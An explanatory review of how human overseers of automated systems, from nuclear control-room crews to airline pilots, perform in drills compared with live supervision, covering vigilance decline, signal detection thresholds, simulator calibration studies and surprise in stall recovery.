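# Why overseers behave differently in drills than in live supervision of autonomous systems

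## What differs between a drill and live supervision

An overseer's job is to notice when an automated system errs and to stop or correct it. Reactor operators, airline pilots, baggage screeners, people in the driving seat of automated cars and programmers who approve the actions of AI agents all do this for part of their day. Serious faults are too rare and too dangerous to serve as tests, so employers and regulators often judge overseers by drills, then depend on them through long stretches of real work in which hardly anything goes wrong.

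An operator at a nuclear power station might spend a training day in a replica of her control room, with an instructor watching. She expects a fault all morning, and when the simulator produces a leak in a coolant pipe, she spots it within a couple of minutes and shuts the reactor down. She then returns to her ordinary shifts, and no pipe leaks for a month. Her employer wants to know how fast she would catch a real leak at four in the morning in the last week of that month, but the drill measured only her speed when she was expecting trouble.

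A drill is any staged or rehearsed exercise in which the danger is not real, such as a simulator session, a run on a test track or a paid study. Live supervision means overseeing the system during real work, where errors have real consequences.

### Watching, trusting and stepping in

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight of an AI system as one or more people deliberately monitoring the system and intervening when professional judgment, a set criterion or the law requires it. They measure its success by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Their work was motivated partly by Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems.

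An overseer may fail at monitoring, by missing a fault, or at intervening, by seeing the fault but lacking the understanding or controls to do anything about it. Gaube and colleagues also distinguish error detection, where the overseer must spot bad behaviour and decide whether to override it, from handover, where the overseer takes over because the system has failed or reached the limit of its competence. A driver who responds promptly when the car signals him to take the wheel has shown that he can manage a handover, but this is weak evidence that he would notice an error the car didn't signal.

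Monitoring depends on trust, on vigilance (watchfulness for signs of danger), and on how long a person can stay vigilant. *Trust in automation*, by Lee and See, defines trust as the attitude that a machine or other agent will help a person reach a goal when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Trust guides how far people rely on systems too complex for them to understand fully. Because the definition includes vulnerability, trust is awkward to study in a drill. A meltdown in a simulated reactor hurts nobody, so an overseer who leaves the reactor unchecked may trust it or may simply not care.

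Automation complacency means checking an automated system too little because it has been reliable so far. High trust in a reliable system can be reasonable, and becomes complacency only when the overseer checks less than the remaining risk calls for. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), complacency appears when other tasks compete with the automated one for the overseer's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not eliminate it. A drill in which the overseer has nothing to do except watch may therefore never produce it.

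The number that organisations can most easily collect is the intervention rate, the share of occasions on which the overseer stops, rejects or corrects the system. By itself it means little. Write *p* for the prevalence, which is the share of all cases that contain a fault. Write *H* for the hit rate, the share of real faults that the overseer catches, and *F* for the false alarm rate, the share of faultless cases in which she wrongly reports a fault or steps in. Then

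intervention rate = *p* × *H* + (1 − *p*) × *F*

Suppose an overseer intervenes in 2% of cases. She may have caught every fault, if 2% of cases had one, or only a fifth of them, if 10% did. If there were no faults, every intervention was a false alarm. Telling these situations apart requires knowing how many real faults there were. The instructor in a drill knows this because he planted the faults, but in live supervision often nobody does, because a missed fault may leave no trace until it does harm. To get around this, an organisation can slip harmless artificial faults, called seeded events, into the overseer's real work and see whether she catches them.

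### What changes between the two settings

At least six things change when an overseer moves from a drill to live supervision. The entries below describe the usual case, but some drills differ.

| | Drill | Live supervision |
|---|---|---|
| How often faults occur | One or more in most sessions | Weeks or years may pass without a serious one |
| Whether the overseer expects one | Yes, and she may guess which kind | Seldom |
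| What is at stake | A grade, a licence, a fee, pride | Lives, property, money |
| Who is watching | An instructor, examiner or researcher, perhaps a camera | Colleagues, or nobody |
| How long the watch lasts | Minutes to a few hours | Whole shifts, over years |
| Trouble-free experience beforehand | Little, since the fault comes soon | Enough to build up trust |

These differences occur together. When faults are rare, the overseer stops expecting them and also accumulates trouble-free experience. A researcher has to vary the two separately to learn which one reduced the overseer's attention, and live records seldom allow that.

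The overseer herself sometimes has more at stake in a drill than in live supervision. An operator can lose her licence by failing a simulator examination, while on a quiet night shift she may have nothing to lose by looking away for five minutes. The consequences of a false alarm also differ. Shutting down a simulated reactor for no reason leads to an awkward debriefing, but if the reactor is real, the owner loses electricity sales and the operator will have to explain herself.

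### Five biases that pull in different directions

Several of these differences affect behaviour through the overseer's motives and expectations. In *Bridging the Simulator Gap*, Shirley and Smidts sorted such effects into five "motivational biases", drawing on earlier research with flight, driving and anaesthesia simulators. They wrote about nuclear control rooms, but little in their scheme is specific to reactors. They put physical differences, such as a simulated plant that reacts at a different speed from the real one, in a separate class of environmental biases.

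Hypervigilance is an overseer's unusual alertness during a drill, caused by being observed or by expecting trouble. Shirley and Smidts cite a study of simulated anaesthesia that found signs of it. In at least 64% of the scenarios, the anaesthetist expected something to go wrong, and in nearly 70% the researchers noted too much attention to the monitors. The recording camera was also a significant distraction in 26% of the scenarios. Asking the anaesthetist to supervise a junior colleague at the same time reduced the hypervigilance, apparently because it gave her something realistic to concentrate on.

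Drills can produce cavalier behaviour, which is unusual carelessness that comes from knowing that nothing real is at stake. Organisers can counter it with rewards and grades, but these produce incentive effects, meaning a boost in vigilance that the overseer would not have at work. Too strong an incentive turns carelessness into hypervigilance. Shirley and Smidts suggest separating the reward from the result, so that participants know they will receive it for an earnest effort, even if their performance isn't perfect.

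Prominent hypothesis bias occurs when an overseer comes to a drill expecting a particular accident. She looks for signs of that accident and may ignore signs of a different one. She will find the fault sooner than she would have on shift if she guessed right, but if the instructor has chosen a different accident, she must first give up her wrong guess and may perform worse than she would have in the plant.

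Finally, policy response bias is the tendency to follow the rules or do what the researcher seems to want. When an evaluator from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission is in the room, an operator is likely to follow every step of a procedure, including steps she might skip while running the real plant. Such a session is good evidence that she knows the procedure, but it reveals little about what she does when no evaluator is present, and it may make her look slower than she is.

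Hypervigilance and incentives make the overseer look better in a drill than she will be on shift, and cavalier behaviour makes her look worse. Prominent hypothesis bias can do either, depending on which accident the instructor picked. Nobody can therefore correct a drill result by subtracting a fixed percentage. The sizes of these effects are much less certain than their directions. The anaesthesia study shows that people in simulators expect trouble, but not how much that expectation improved their care. Shirley and Smidts used student operators to test a method of measuring the biases, and they warn against applying their numbers to professionals.

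### Mackworth's clock

Watch length is a separate factor, and the first evidence on it came from live supervision. During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching their screens for blips that indicated German submarines. The longer they watched, the more blips they missed, so high stakes were evidently not enough to keep them alert. They had extensive training and obvious motivation, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the early 1990s published by the US National Research Council.

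The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem in the laboratory at the Royal Air Force's request. Shalev describes the apparatus in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. A six-inch pointer, like the hand of a clock, moved around a plain white surface by the same distance every second. Occasionally it skipped a step, and the participant had to report the skip. In 20 minutes, the pointer made about 1,200 movements and 12 of them were skips, a prevalence of 1%. Sessions lasted up to two hours.

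After the first half hour, participants missed markedly more skips, and they did not recover during the session. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports an initial fall in accuracy of about 10%, followed by a more gradual decline. This decline in detection over time is called the vigilance decrement, and later experimenters found it in many other tasks. It is typically complete within 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of the loss in the first 15, so a drill that introduces its fault after ten minutes tests the overseer before much of the decline has happened.

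A half-hour break fully restored performance. In another condition that bears on drills, Mackworth had participants watch the clock while waiting for instructions by telephone. After an hour, they received a single message encouraging them to try harder. Waiting for it made them perform worse overall, but they improved sharply when it arrived. Shalev calls it a motivating message. The review *The vigilance decrement* (2025) instead classes the call as an interruption, like the break, and adds that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. The two readings have different implications for control room design, and the experiment, as both sources describe it, does not settle which is right.

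In the other condition, a second display showed an aircraft that supposedly entered a danger zone after an hour. Mackworth told participants to be on high alert at that point and to expect more signals, but this made no difference to how many skips they caught.

### Sensitivity and the threshold for reporting a fault

An overseer's hit rate can fall because she has become worse at telling faults from normal operation, or because she has become more reluctant to report a fault when she is unsure. Signal detection theory separates these two causes. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who oversee AI, where the faults are inaccurate and unfair outputs.

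The theory assumes that every case gives the overseer some amount of evidence that something is wrong. The amount varies among faultless cases, and a plot of how often each amount occurs is a bell curve. Faulty cases form another bell curve, further to the right. Since the curves overlap, some faultless cases look worse than some faulty ones, and no overseer can be right every time. Sensitivity, written *d′* ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The threshold, or criterion, is the minimum amount of evidence at which the overseer reports a fault. Lowering it lets her catch more faults but also causes more false alarms, while greater sensitivity lets her catch more faults with fewer false alarms.

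It is easy to mistake a change in sensitivity for a change in criterion. *The vigilance decrement* recounts a 1961 symposium at which one participant reported that with practice people made more correct detections and fewer false ones, and supposed that their criteria had become stricter. The psychologist Donald Broadbent disagreed, because a stricter criterion would have reduced both numbers. Practice had instead moved the signal and noise distributions further apart, making signals easier to distinguish from noise.

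An ideal observer, who knows the prevalence and the cost of each kind of error, chooses the threshold that makes the expected cost as low as possible. If correct decisions cost nothing, the rule is to say "fault" whenever the evidence is at least β times as likely in a faulty case as in a faultless one, where

β = [(1 − *p*) / *p*] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

If the two bell curves have equal width and evidence is measured from the centre of the faultless curve, the threshold is *d′*/2 + ln(β)/*d′*. The hit rate is the share of the faulty curve above the threshold, and the false alarm rate is the share of the faultless curve above it.

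In this example, the overseer is fairly good at telling faults from normal operation (*d′* = 2) in both the drill and live supervision. Only the prevalence of faults and the consequences of errors differ.

| Prevalence | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Threshold | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Intervention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1.0 | 84% | 16% | 50% |
| 1% | 1 | 3.3 | 10% | 0.05% | 0.15% |
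| 1% | 99 | 1.0 | 84% | 16% | 17% |

When half of the cases contain faults and misses count the same as false alarms, the ideal observer catches about 84% of the faults. At 1% prevalence, the observer catches only about 10%, despite seeing exactly as well as before. The observer has adopted a stricter threshold for reporting faults, which minimizes total errors even though the result looks like negligence. In 10,000 cases with 100 faults, the strict threshold gives about 90 misses and 5 false alarms, for a total of about 95 errors. The old threshold would have given only 16 misses, but some 1,570 false alarms. The strict observer does only slightly better than someone who never reports anything, who would make 100 errors.

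If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, its severity exactly offsets the rarity of faults at 1% prevalence. β then returns to 1, the hit rate returns to 84%, and the 1,570 false alarms become worth accepting.

An overseer can do far worse on shift than in the simulator without any lapse of attention, because she has adjusted to how rare faults are in live work. High stakes can close this gap, but only if she feels them. If a false alarm brings her a reprimand and a miss would mostly hurt strangers, it may be in her interest to require much more evidence before raising an alarm than the public would want.

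People do not respond to rarity and stakes as an ideal observer would. Given Mackworth's danger-zone warning, an ideal observer who believed it would have lowered the threshold for reporting and caught more skips, but the participants did not. People do adjust to prevalence, and in a 1969 experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun both hits and false alarms rose as targets became more common, but they seem to follow a different rule from the ideal one. Craig's 1978 reanalysis of 30 published studies supported the idea that watchers begin by overestimating how many signals there will be, then cut back until the number of their reports roughly matches the number of signals. With *d′* = 2 and a prevalence of 1%, someone who followed this rule would catch about 32% of the faults, which is three times as many as an ideal observer who weighs misses and false alarms equally, and well under half as many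 as one who weighs misses much more heavily.

*The vigilance decrement* reviews a disagreement about how much of that decrement the threshold explains. In the 1970s Swets, one of the developers of signal detection theory, concluded that a stricter threshold accounts for at least part of the decline in almost every case, and often for all of it. In 1995 See, Howe, Warm and Dember pooled 42 studies and found that sensitivity also fell in the great majority of 138 experimental conditions. Thomson and colleagues objected in 2016 that many such losses may be measurement artifacts, because when false alarms are already close to zero they cannot fall further, so a stricter threshold shows up only as lost hits and looks like lost sensitivity. The reviewers accept that this can happen but think it goes too far to dismiss every loss of sensitivity this way. They also suggest that for part of a long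 watch the person may be looking elsewhere or thinking about something else, in which case neither the curves nor the threshold explains the missed signals.

The remedy depends on which of these is at work. An overseer whose threshold has drifted upwards might respond to seeded events or to a change in how her employer treats false alarms, while one whose attention has wandered probably needs a shorter watch. The reviewers urge caution in applying laboratory results to real work, because researchers often designed their tasks to produce enough false alarms to apply the theory, and real watches produce few.

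Training also affects subsequent performance. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites several experiments in which people who had practised with frequent signals did better in a later test than people who had practised with rare ones, whether signals in that test were frequent or rare. A drill with many faults may therefore make someone a better overseer on shift, even though her drill results overstate how well she will do there.

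## Nuclear operators in the simulator and in the plant

American reactor designers of the 1970s had to decide which safety actions to automate and which to leave to the operators, who oversee the automatic systems and back them up. Many followed a "ten-minute rule", under which they did not rely on operators to act in the first ten minutes of an accident. Bott and Haas, in *Safety Related Operator Action*, found no written basis for this rule. An industry group began drafting a formal standard in 1973. The Atomic Energy Commission, then the regulator, voted against the first draft because it wanted more automation, and suggested margins as long as an hour. Later drafts gave operators more time in rarer and more severe accidents, partly to let them recover from the shock. There was almost no objective evidence of how long operators took to act.

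Bott and Haas, of Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, looked for real response times in plant logs and in the reports that plant owners file with the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). They identified 56 occasions on which a pressurised-water reactor's emergency cooling had started unnecessarily, and found timings for 44 of them. Timings were much scarcer for most other types of event. Bott and Haas found them for only one of 20 leaks in steam generator tubes and for none of 12 power losses at boiling-water reactors.

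They also asked operators to estimate how quickly people respond when emergency cooling starts automatically. On average, the operators thought half of responses would come within 34 seconds and 90% within 75 seconds. In the plant records, half came within 1.7 minutes and 90% within 6 minutes. The recorded times ran until the crew had found the cause and stopped injecting water, which may be more than some operators had in mind. Even so, the operators seem to have greatly overestimated their speed.

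Errors of this size matter a great deal for a ten-minute rule. Bott and Haas described both sets of times with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times form a bell curve. Most responses fall fairly near the median, but a few take many times longer. The share of responses slower than a time *T* is

1 − Φ(ln(*T* / median) / σ)

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given point, and σ measures the spread. The medians and 90% points give a σ of about 0.98 for the plant records and 0.62 for the operators' estimates. At ten minutes, the plant records imply that 3.6% of responses would still be missing, while the operators' estimates imply about one in 600,000. Both figures extend a fitted curve into its tail, where there were few or no observations, but a designer who relied on the operators' opinion would have seen no risk at all.

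### Timing the first correct action

Bott and Haas concluded that there were too few real emergencies to support the standard on their own, but perhaps enough to check simulators against. In March 1980, Oak Ridge began a programme for the NRC to collect times from both simulators and plants. The NRC's action plan after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island also called for data on operator performance.

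Beare, Crowe and colleagues (1982) explained in *Criteria for Safety-Related Nuclear Power Plant Operator Actions* that if simulator times bore a consistent relation to plant times, researchers could stage as many emergencies as they needed and convert the results. Their exercises involved 24 groups of operators from three utilities and ten simulated events at a boiling-water reactor. Bott, Haas and colleagues (1981), in an earlier report with the same main title, had tested ten crews on seven events at a pressurised-water reactor.

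The researchers measured the time from the first sign of trouble in the control room to the first correct manual action by anyone in the crew. They treated that action as evidence that the crew had at least begun to understand the situation. The simulator's computer recorded every switch movement, so these times were precise.

This measure shows how fast a crew intervenes once the control room displays a sign of trouble, but not how well anyone was watching beforehand. Krois and Haas (1985), in *Collection and Analysis of Training Simulator Data*, explain that observers could not score much of the monitoring directly, because they could never be certain that an operator had not checked a particular display. The measure also gives no hit rate, since a crew that never acts has no response time. Even a crew that acts quickly may still misdiagnose the accident. The researchers counted omitted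 actions separately and found that operators left out about 5% of the steps they should have taken.

### Faster and more uniform in the simulator

The Center for Nuclear Studies at Memphis State University collected the plant times, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's calibration report, *Criteria for safety-related nuclear power plant operator actions* (NRC, NUREG/CR-3092, 1983). An earlier conference paper by three members of the team, *Response times of nuclear power plant operations* (Beare, Dorris and Kozinsky, 1982), reported preliminary findings that experienced operators generally responded faster in the simulator than in the plant, and that their simulator times varied less. Krois and Haas later put the difference for experienced boiling-water-reactor operators at a factor of six to seven.

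Beare, Dorris and Kozinsky also separated step events, which happen suddenly, from ramp events, which develop slowly. A sudden pump failure would be a step event, and a small leak that gradually lowers a tank's level would be a ramp event. In the plant, operators took much longer to respond to ramp events than to step events, and their response times varied much more. Neither difference appeared in the simulator.

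A likely explanation is that an overseer's expectations matter more when an event develops slowly. When a pump stops, an alarm sounds whether or not anyone is looking for trouble. A slowly falling level looks at first like ordinary variation, and an operator on a quiet shift has good reason to treat it that way. An operator who expects emergencies in the simulator will become suspicious much sooner. The researchers did not test this explanation, and the variety of real circumstances could produce the same pattern. They thought this variety caused the extreme spread of plant times.

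Whatever its cause, this pattern means that no single factor can convert simulator times to plant times for both kinds of event. If ramp events take much longer than step events in the plant but not in the simulator, the ratio of plant time to simulator time must be larger for ramp events. A factor derived from a mixture of the two would overstate the delay for sudden failures and understate it for gradual ones.

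A factor that corrects the median would also miss many of the slowest responses. Across all events, the time within which 95% of responses came averaged five times the median. For example, half of the crews in a simulator might act within 20 seconds and 95% within a minute. If the plant median is 6.5 times longer, it is 130 seconds, and 95% of plant responses come within five times that, or nearly 11 minutes. Multiplying the simulator's one minute by 6.5 gives only six and a half minutes. The simulator is least informative about the slowest crews, whom a safety standard has to allow for.

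The programme also tested the draft standard's assumption that severe accidents slow people down. Beare, Crowe and colleagues found no systematic relation between an event's severity and how quickly operators responded. This is weak evidence against the assumption, because a simulated accident may cause little of the shock that the extra time was meant to allow for.

### The pressurised-water crews

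Krois and Haas report that relatively inexperienced operators of pressurised-water reactors showed no such advantage in the simulator, where their times were as long as typical plant times or longer. A later analysis used records from the plant that the simulator was modelled on and found the times in the two settings to be closer. The revised result gives little reason to think that these crews were slower in the simulator, but it does not reproduce the sixfold gap either.

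The two groups differed in experience, but they also ran different types of reactor and faced different events, so experience may not explain the gap. It could contribute if practised operators know how simulator sessions usually go while newer ones are still learning the controls, but other results from the same research do not clearly support this explanation. Krois and Haas found that the effects of experience on response times were inconsistent across experiments. In a later experiment with boiling-water-reactor crews, those with less experienced supervisors tended to finish their tasks sooner.

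The revision matters because the apparent difference shrank when the researchers compared the simulator with its own plant instead of with a collection of other plants. The boiling-water comparison might have changed too if they had matched it the same way.

### Weak points in the comparison

Krois and Haas called the calibration findings "suggestive, though certainly not conclusive". Many owners' reports lacked a proper chronology or had misleading titles, and plants differed in which records they kept. Operators usually rounded times in handwritten logs to the nearest minute and often made the entries some time after the event.

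Rounding could turn a 20-second response into zero or one minute. Such errors roughly cancel over many events, so rounding is unlikely to have produced a sixfold difference in typical response times. But it would add spread, which may explain some of the greater variability in the plant.

Late or mistaken entries could bias the comparison in either direction. Bott and Haas describe a relief valve that opened at 22:00 according to one plant document and at 22:08 according to the supervisor's log. They judged 22:00 to be more accurate and thought the operator had probably recognised the problem at 22:08. Anyone with only the supervisor's log would have missed this eight-minute delay. When in doubt, Bott and Haas chose the longer response time, which was cautious for setting a safety standard but would exaggerate any gap between plant and simulator.

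More than 20 of the 56 real needless starts of emergency cooling happened at a single plant. Its operators had more practice with this event than most, and perhaps more reason to suspect a false alarm, so their response times may differ from those of a crew facing it for the first time.

The crews in the simulator did not know which events they would face. The researchers told them to respond as they would in the plant and asked them not to discuss the exercises with other operators. This made it harder to prepare for a particular accident, but the crews were there for training and must have expected some kind of accident. Krois and Haas thought it reasonable to suppose that this expectation made the crews quicker to detect symptoms. Shirley and Smidts describe this effect as hypervigilance, and the calibration studies had no condition without it.

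Real operators may also have been slower for good reasons. Before stopping emergency cooling, a crew has to be sure that the reactor does not need it, while in a simulator the same caution slows the crew in an exercise that cannot hurt anyone. The records do not separate the time operators spent checking from the time before they noticed anything. The evidence supports a real difference for experienced boiling-water crews, but the factor of six or seven reflects an unknown mix of inattention, caution, awkward circumstances and poor timekeeping.

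Kozinsky, Gray and colleagues used a better design in the team's last report, *Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1984). They took an event that had happened at a boiling-water reactor and re-created it in that plant's simulator with an experienced crew. Because the event and the plant were the same, fewer things differed between the two settings. They also concluded that time alone was an unsatisfactory basis for assigning tasks to operators, since too little time may guarantee failure but operators can still fail when they have enough.

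The NRC never adopted the time criteria that had prompted the research. According to NRC's *Item B-17*, the agency resolved the issue in 2000 without new or revised requirements. Its staff judged that other changes had addressed the safety concern, including better operator training, simulators modelled on individual plants, and emergency procedures based on symptoms instead of a diagnosis. The NRC therefore came to rely more on simulators without having settled how to convert simulator results into estimates of performance in the plant.

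### An experiment with student operators

The calibration studies compared whole settings, so it was impossible to tell which difference mattered. Shirley and Smidts instead worked only in a simulator at Ohio State University and varied the conditions that might make behaviour there artificial.

The participants were 30 students on a course in nuclear plant operation. They worked in pairs, with one reading the procedures and giving directions while the other read the instruments and operated the controls. The analysis covered 41 sessions, 32 from 2015 and nine from 2014. Some sessions were ungraded practice and others were part of the final exam. Some accidents were familiar from the course, while others added a complication, such as a second failure. The 2015 students had also received more training because the course had changed.

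After each session the students rated how real it had felt and how well prepared they had been. They also reported which accidents they had expected and whether they were worried about their grades. The researchers measured how long the crew took to shut the reactor down, and how much longer it took to settle on a diagnosis. They divided each time by the average for that accident to compare easy accidents with hard ones. They then fitted linear equations that linked the conditions to the students' ratings, and the ratings to the times.

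Exam conditions made the simulator feel about 1.1 levels more real on a five-level scale. Each one-level drop in realism added about 7% to the time before shutdown. These estimates imply that crews shut the reactor down about 8% sooner in an exam than in practice, which fits the idea that some students were careless when nothing was at stake.

Students who more strongly expected the wrong accident shut the reactor down sooner but took longer to diagnose the actual one. Shirley and Smidts explain that every accident in the study called for a shutdown, so expecting any accident helped with that step. A drill that measured only the time to shutdown would have made expecting the wrong accident look helpful.

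Shirley and Smidts also used their equations to show how one might predict behaviour in a real control room. They assumed that unreality would fall by two levels and that false expectations, which averaged 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, would disappear. The predicted change in the time to shutdown, as a share of the average, was

0.071 × (−2) − 0.493 × (−0.14) ≈ −0.07

The model predicts that a crew that took 530 seconds in the simulator would take about 491 in the plant. Similar assumptions cut the time to diagnosis by about 13%, from 895 seconds to 782. Operators are therefore slightly faster in the plant according to the model, whereas the calibration studies found experienced crews several times slower there.

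This contradiction comes mostly from what the model leaves out. It accounts for the fact that the real control room feels real, and so removes the carelessness of the drill. It does not remove the general expectation that something is about to go wrong, because the survey asked which accident the students expected and every session contained one. The researchers also treated hypervigilance as the opposite of carelessness instead of measuring it separately, so the model cannot represent a crew that takes the exercise lightly but still expects an alarm. Shirley and Smidts themselves say that operators would generally be expected to need more time in the plant.

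The numbers are also a poor guide to licensed crews because the participants were students, who have neither years of trouble-free shifts behind them nor a licence to lose. The researchers assumed the values for the real control room and did not observe anyone working in one. They calculated that 41 sessions gave them only a 16% chance of confirming a model's close fit if it did fit closely, and recommended about 300 sessions for conclusive results with these models. Several of the estimated effects could easily be due to chance. The experiment is more useful as evidence that researchers can vary and measure these biases, and that one bias can speed up one part of a response while slowing another.

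### Simulator data in human reliability analysis

Human reliability analysis estimates the probability that people will fail at a task, so that engineers can include human error in calculations of a plant's overall risk. When NRC staff assessed the proposed time criteria in 1982, for example, they assumed that trained operators would fail about once in 100 attempts during the stressful early phase of an accident and once in 1,000 later on. They gave automatic controls a failure rate of about one in 10,000. An error in the estimate for operators can change which actions seem worth automating.

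Analysts get much of their evidence from simulators. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Simulator Studies for HRA Purposes* records that an international working group recognised control room simulators as a valuable source of data and proposed a workshop on using them, which took place in Budapest in 2009. The NRC later sponsored a database called SACADA (Scenario Authoring, Characterization and Debriefing Application). It collects data on operators' performance during simulator training, both to improve that training and to support estimates of human error probabilities (Chang and Franklin, 2018, *SACADA Data for HEP Estimates*).

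A large database makes estimates of simulator performance more precise but no more representative of performance in the plant. If crews in training are alert because they expect an accident, recording more sessions will measure that alertness more precisely without showing how alert crews are in the plant. Shirley and Smidts point out that SACADA's data-collection tool does not account for simulator bias, which they describe as widely acknowledged but not systematically addressed.

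Analysts can instead use judgement to adjust for the gap. *A Comparison of Operator Response Times Predicted by the HCR Model* (1990) compared response times from a full-scale simulator with a standard model of how quickly operators respond. The data agreed with the model's basic framework. The study also used operators' opinions of how their behaviour differs between simulator and plant to criticise parts of the model. Operators know things about their work that simulators don't record, but Bott and Haas's survey suggests that they are less reliable when judging speed.

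Better evidence would require many more licensed operators, who are hard to recruit. *Novices as models of expert operators* describes this shortage as an obstacle to adequately powered research. The NRC continues to collect human performance data in simulators for its guidance and reliability methods. SACADA could help provide a large enough sample. Shirley and Smidts cite an expected 560 scenarios a year and estimate that about 200 would be enough to judge some of the effects they studied. Those sessions would need added questions about what the crew expected and how real the exercise felt.

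Shirley and Smidts also recommend surveying operators who have dealt with accidents on shift, and running simulator sessions of routine work. A crew that has sat through several uneventful sessions can no longer be sure that a fault is coming. Such sessions use expensive simulator time and produce no response times, but they would let researchers measure how much of a crew's speed depends on expecting an emergency.

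## Airline pilots who meet a practised emergency without warning

On an airliner the autopilot does most of the flying, while the pilots oversee it and take over when it disconnects or goes wrong. The nuclear studies suggested that crews respond quickly in a simulator partly because they expect an accident, but the simulator and the plant also differed in many other ways. Aviation researchers have come closer to isolating the effect of expectation by giving pilots an emergency they have practised, in the same kind of simulator, and varying how much they know beforehand.

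### How pilots rehearse emergencies

Airline pilots regularly return to the simulator to practise emergencies and to show an examiner they can handle them. Regulations standardise these checks, which lets examiners judge every pilot by the same criteria, and airlines often run practice sessions in a similar way. After a few rounds, a pilot knows which emergencies to expect and roughly when, so she may never practise recognising an engine failure she isn't expecting.

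During a simulated take-off, pilots quickly interpret the slightest abnormality as an engine failure, according to Aviation Week's *Handling Surprises In The Real World, Part 2*. That guess is better in a simulator than on a real runway, where many other things go wrong. Boeing engineers examined 69 real take-offs that crews had abandoned at high speed. The crews had misread the cause in 53.8% of them, according to Aviation Week's *Handling Surprises In The Real World*. The cases came from an official study of runway overruns, so they probably over-represent decisions that ended badly.

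The same article cites David Woods, who researches human-machine systems at Ohio State University. He estimates that a response taking 5 to 10 seconds in the simulator might take twice as long in a real aircraft. Flight recorders from eight real abandoned take-offs show reaction times of 4.1 to 9.2 seconds, with an average of 6.5, but without matching simulator runs these times can't confirm his estimate.

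### The same emergencies in an unfamiliar form

In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), the NASA psychologist Steve Casner and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested whether predictable training matters. They put 18 working Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic 747 simulator. According to *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress* (Diarra, Marchitto and colleagues, 2023), the pilots faced a stall, wind shear (an abrupt change in the wind) and an engine failure on take-off. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover.

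The pilots faced these emergencies both as training presents them and in circumstances it usually leaves out. All 18 responded correctly to every emergency in the familiar form. In the unfamiliar form, they frequently struggled or made critical errors, according to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society. Geven concluded that pilots have to learn to recognise an emergency in its various forms, and that ordinary drills do not teach this.

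Every pilot passed the familiar version of the emergency, so a trainer could not use those results to tell which pilots would cope with the unfamiliar one. However, the experiment does not isolate the effect of a warning, because the emergency that came without one also took place in a new setting. Either change could have caused the errors.

### One stall, announced and unannounced

In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) noted that Casner's team had not reported checking whether the pilots were surprised. Landman's team designed an experiment that included this check and had each pilot face the same stall twice.

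Twenty male airline pilots, with an average of about 7,000 flying hours, took part. After a briefing on the US regulator's stall recovery procedure, they practised recovering from eight dangerous situations, four of them stalls. Each pilot repeated the last one until he could push the nose down quickly and firmly enough, which took two or three attempts on average. As a cover story, the researchers had told the pilots that a second part of the session would be about illusions that disorient pilots.

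A sudden tailwind caused the test stall by taking 75 knots off the airspeed in five seconds, while the simulator secretly adjusted the controls to raise the nose. In the announced version, the pilot knew that he would stall on crossing a landmark. In the unannounced version, he expected to begin a climb there and experience an illusion. Just before the landmark, the experimenter asked him to rate his motion sickness on a scale beside the throttle, which drew his eyes away from the instruments, and the stall began. Half of the pilots had the unannounced stall first, and the order made no significant difference.

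| Measure | Announced | Unannounced |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off the automatic throttle first | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Began by lowering the nose | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Lowered it promptly and enough to avoid further stall warnings | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Used the trim control to help | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Average time to first response | 2.0 s | 4.1 s |
| Average duration of recovery | 22.8 s | 21.9 s |
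| Average height lost | 1,508 ft | 1,693 ft |
| Average rise in heart rate, beats per minute | 14.7 | 14.2 |
| Average anxiety, from 0 to 10 | 3.3 | 4.1 |

The pilots rated their surprise at 8.4 out of 10 in the unannounced stall and 1.4 in the announced one, so the deception worked. Fourteen of them followed fewer steps of the procedure in the unannounced stall than in the announced one, six followed the same number, and none followed more.

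Surprise made much less difference to the outcome. Every pilot recovered, and none came close to a critical safety limit. The surprised pilots lost about 12% more height, but the differences in heart rate, anxiety and the time they took to recover once they had begun to respond were small enough to be due to chance. An examiner who checked only whether the aircraft recovered would have missed the large effect of surprise on how well the pilots performed the steps.

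Kinney (2018), in *Physiological Arousal, Information Processing, Performance and Expertise*, objects that the pilots were distracted as well as surprised, so distraction could equally explain their errors. It probably explains some of the two-second delay, since a pilot has to look back at his instruments before he can respond. It may also have affected the order of the pilots' actions. The stall made one wing drop, and a pilot who looked back late could have found the aircraft already rolling and tried to level the wings first. The pilots thought the distraction was typical of real flying. The experiment is therefore a fair test of meeting a stall while busy with something else, but it overstates the effect of the missing announcement alone.

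The pilots' skill was also limited. Even with a warning, only half of them controlled the aircraft's nose well enough to meet the researchers' standard, and Landman and colleagues acknowledge that surprise might affect fully proficient pilots less.

### Startle, surprise and the missing cue

Pilots and regulators often use "startle" and "surprise" interchangeably, but Diarra and colleagues separate them. Startle is a fast, involuntary reaction to something sudden and intense, such as a loud bang, and may occur even when the pilot knows the bang is coming. The muscles tense, the heart speeds up, and thinking may suffer for up to a minute. Surprise arises when events do not match a person's expectations. It can develop slowly, and even the absence of an expected event can cause it. A subtle autopilot failure, for example, can surprise a pilot without startling her.

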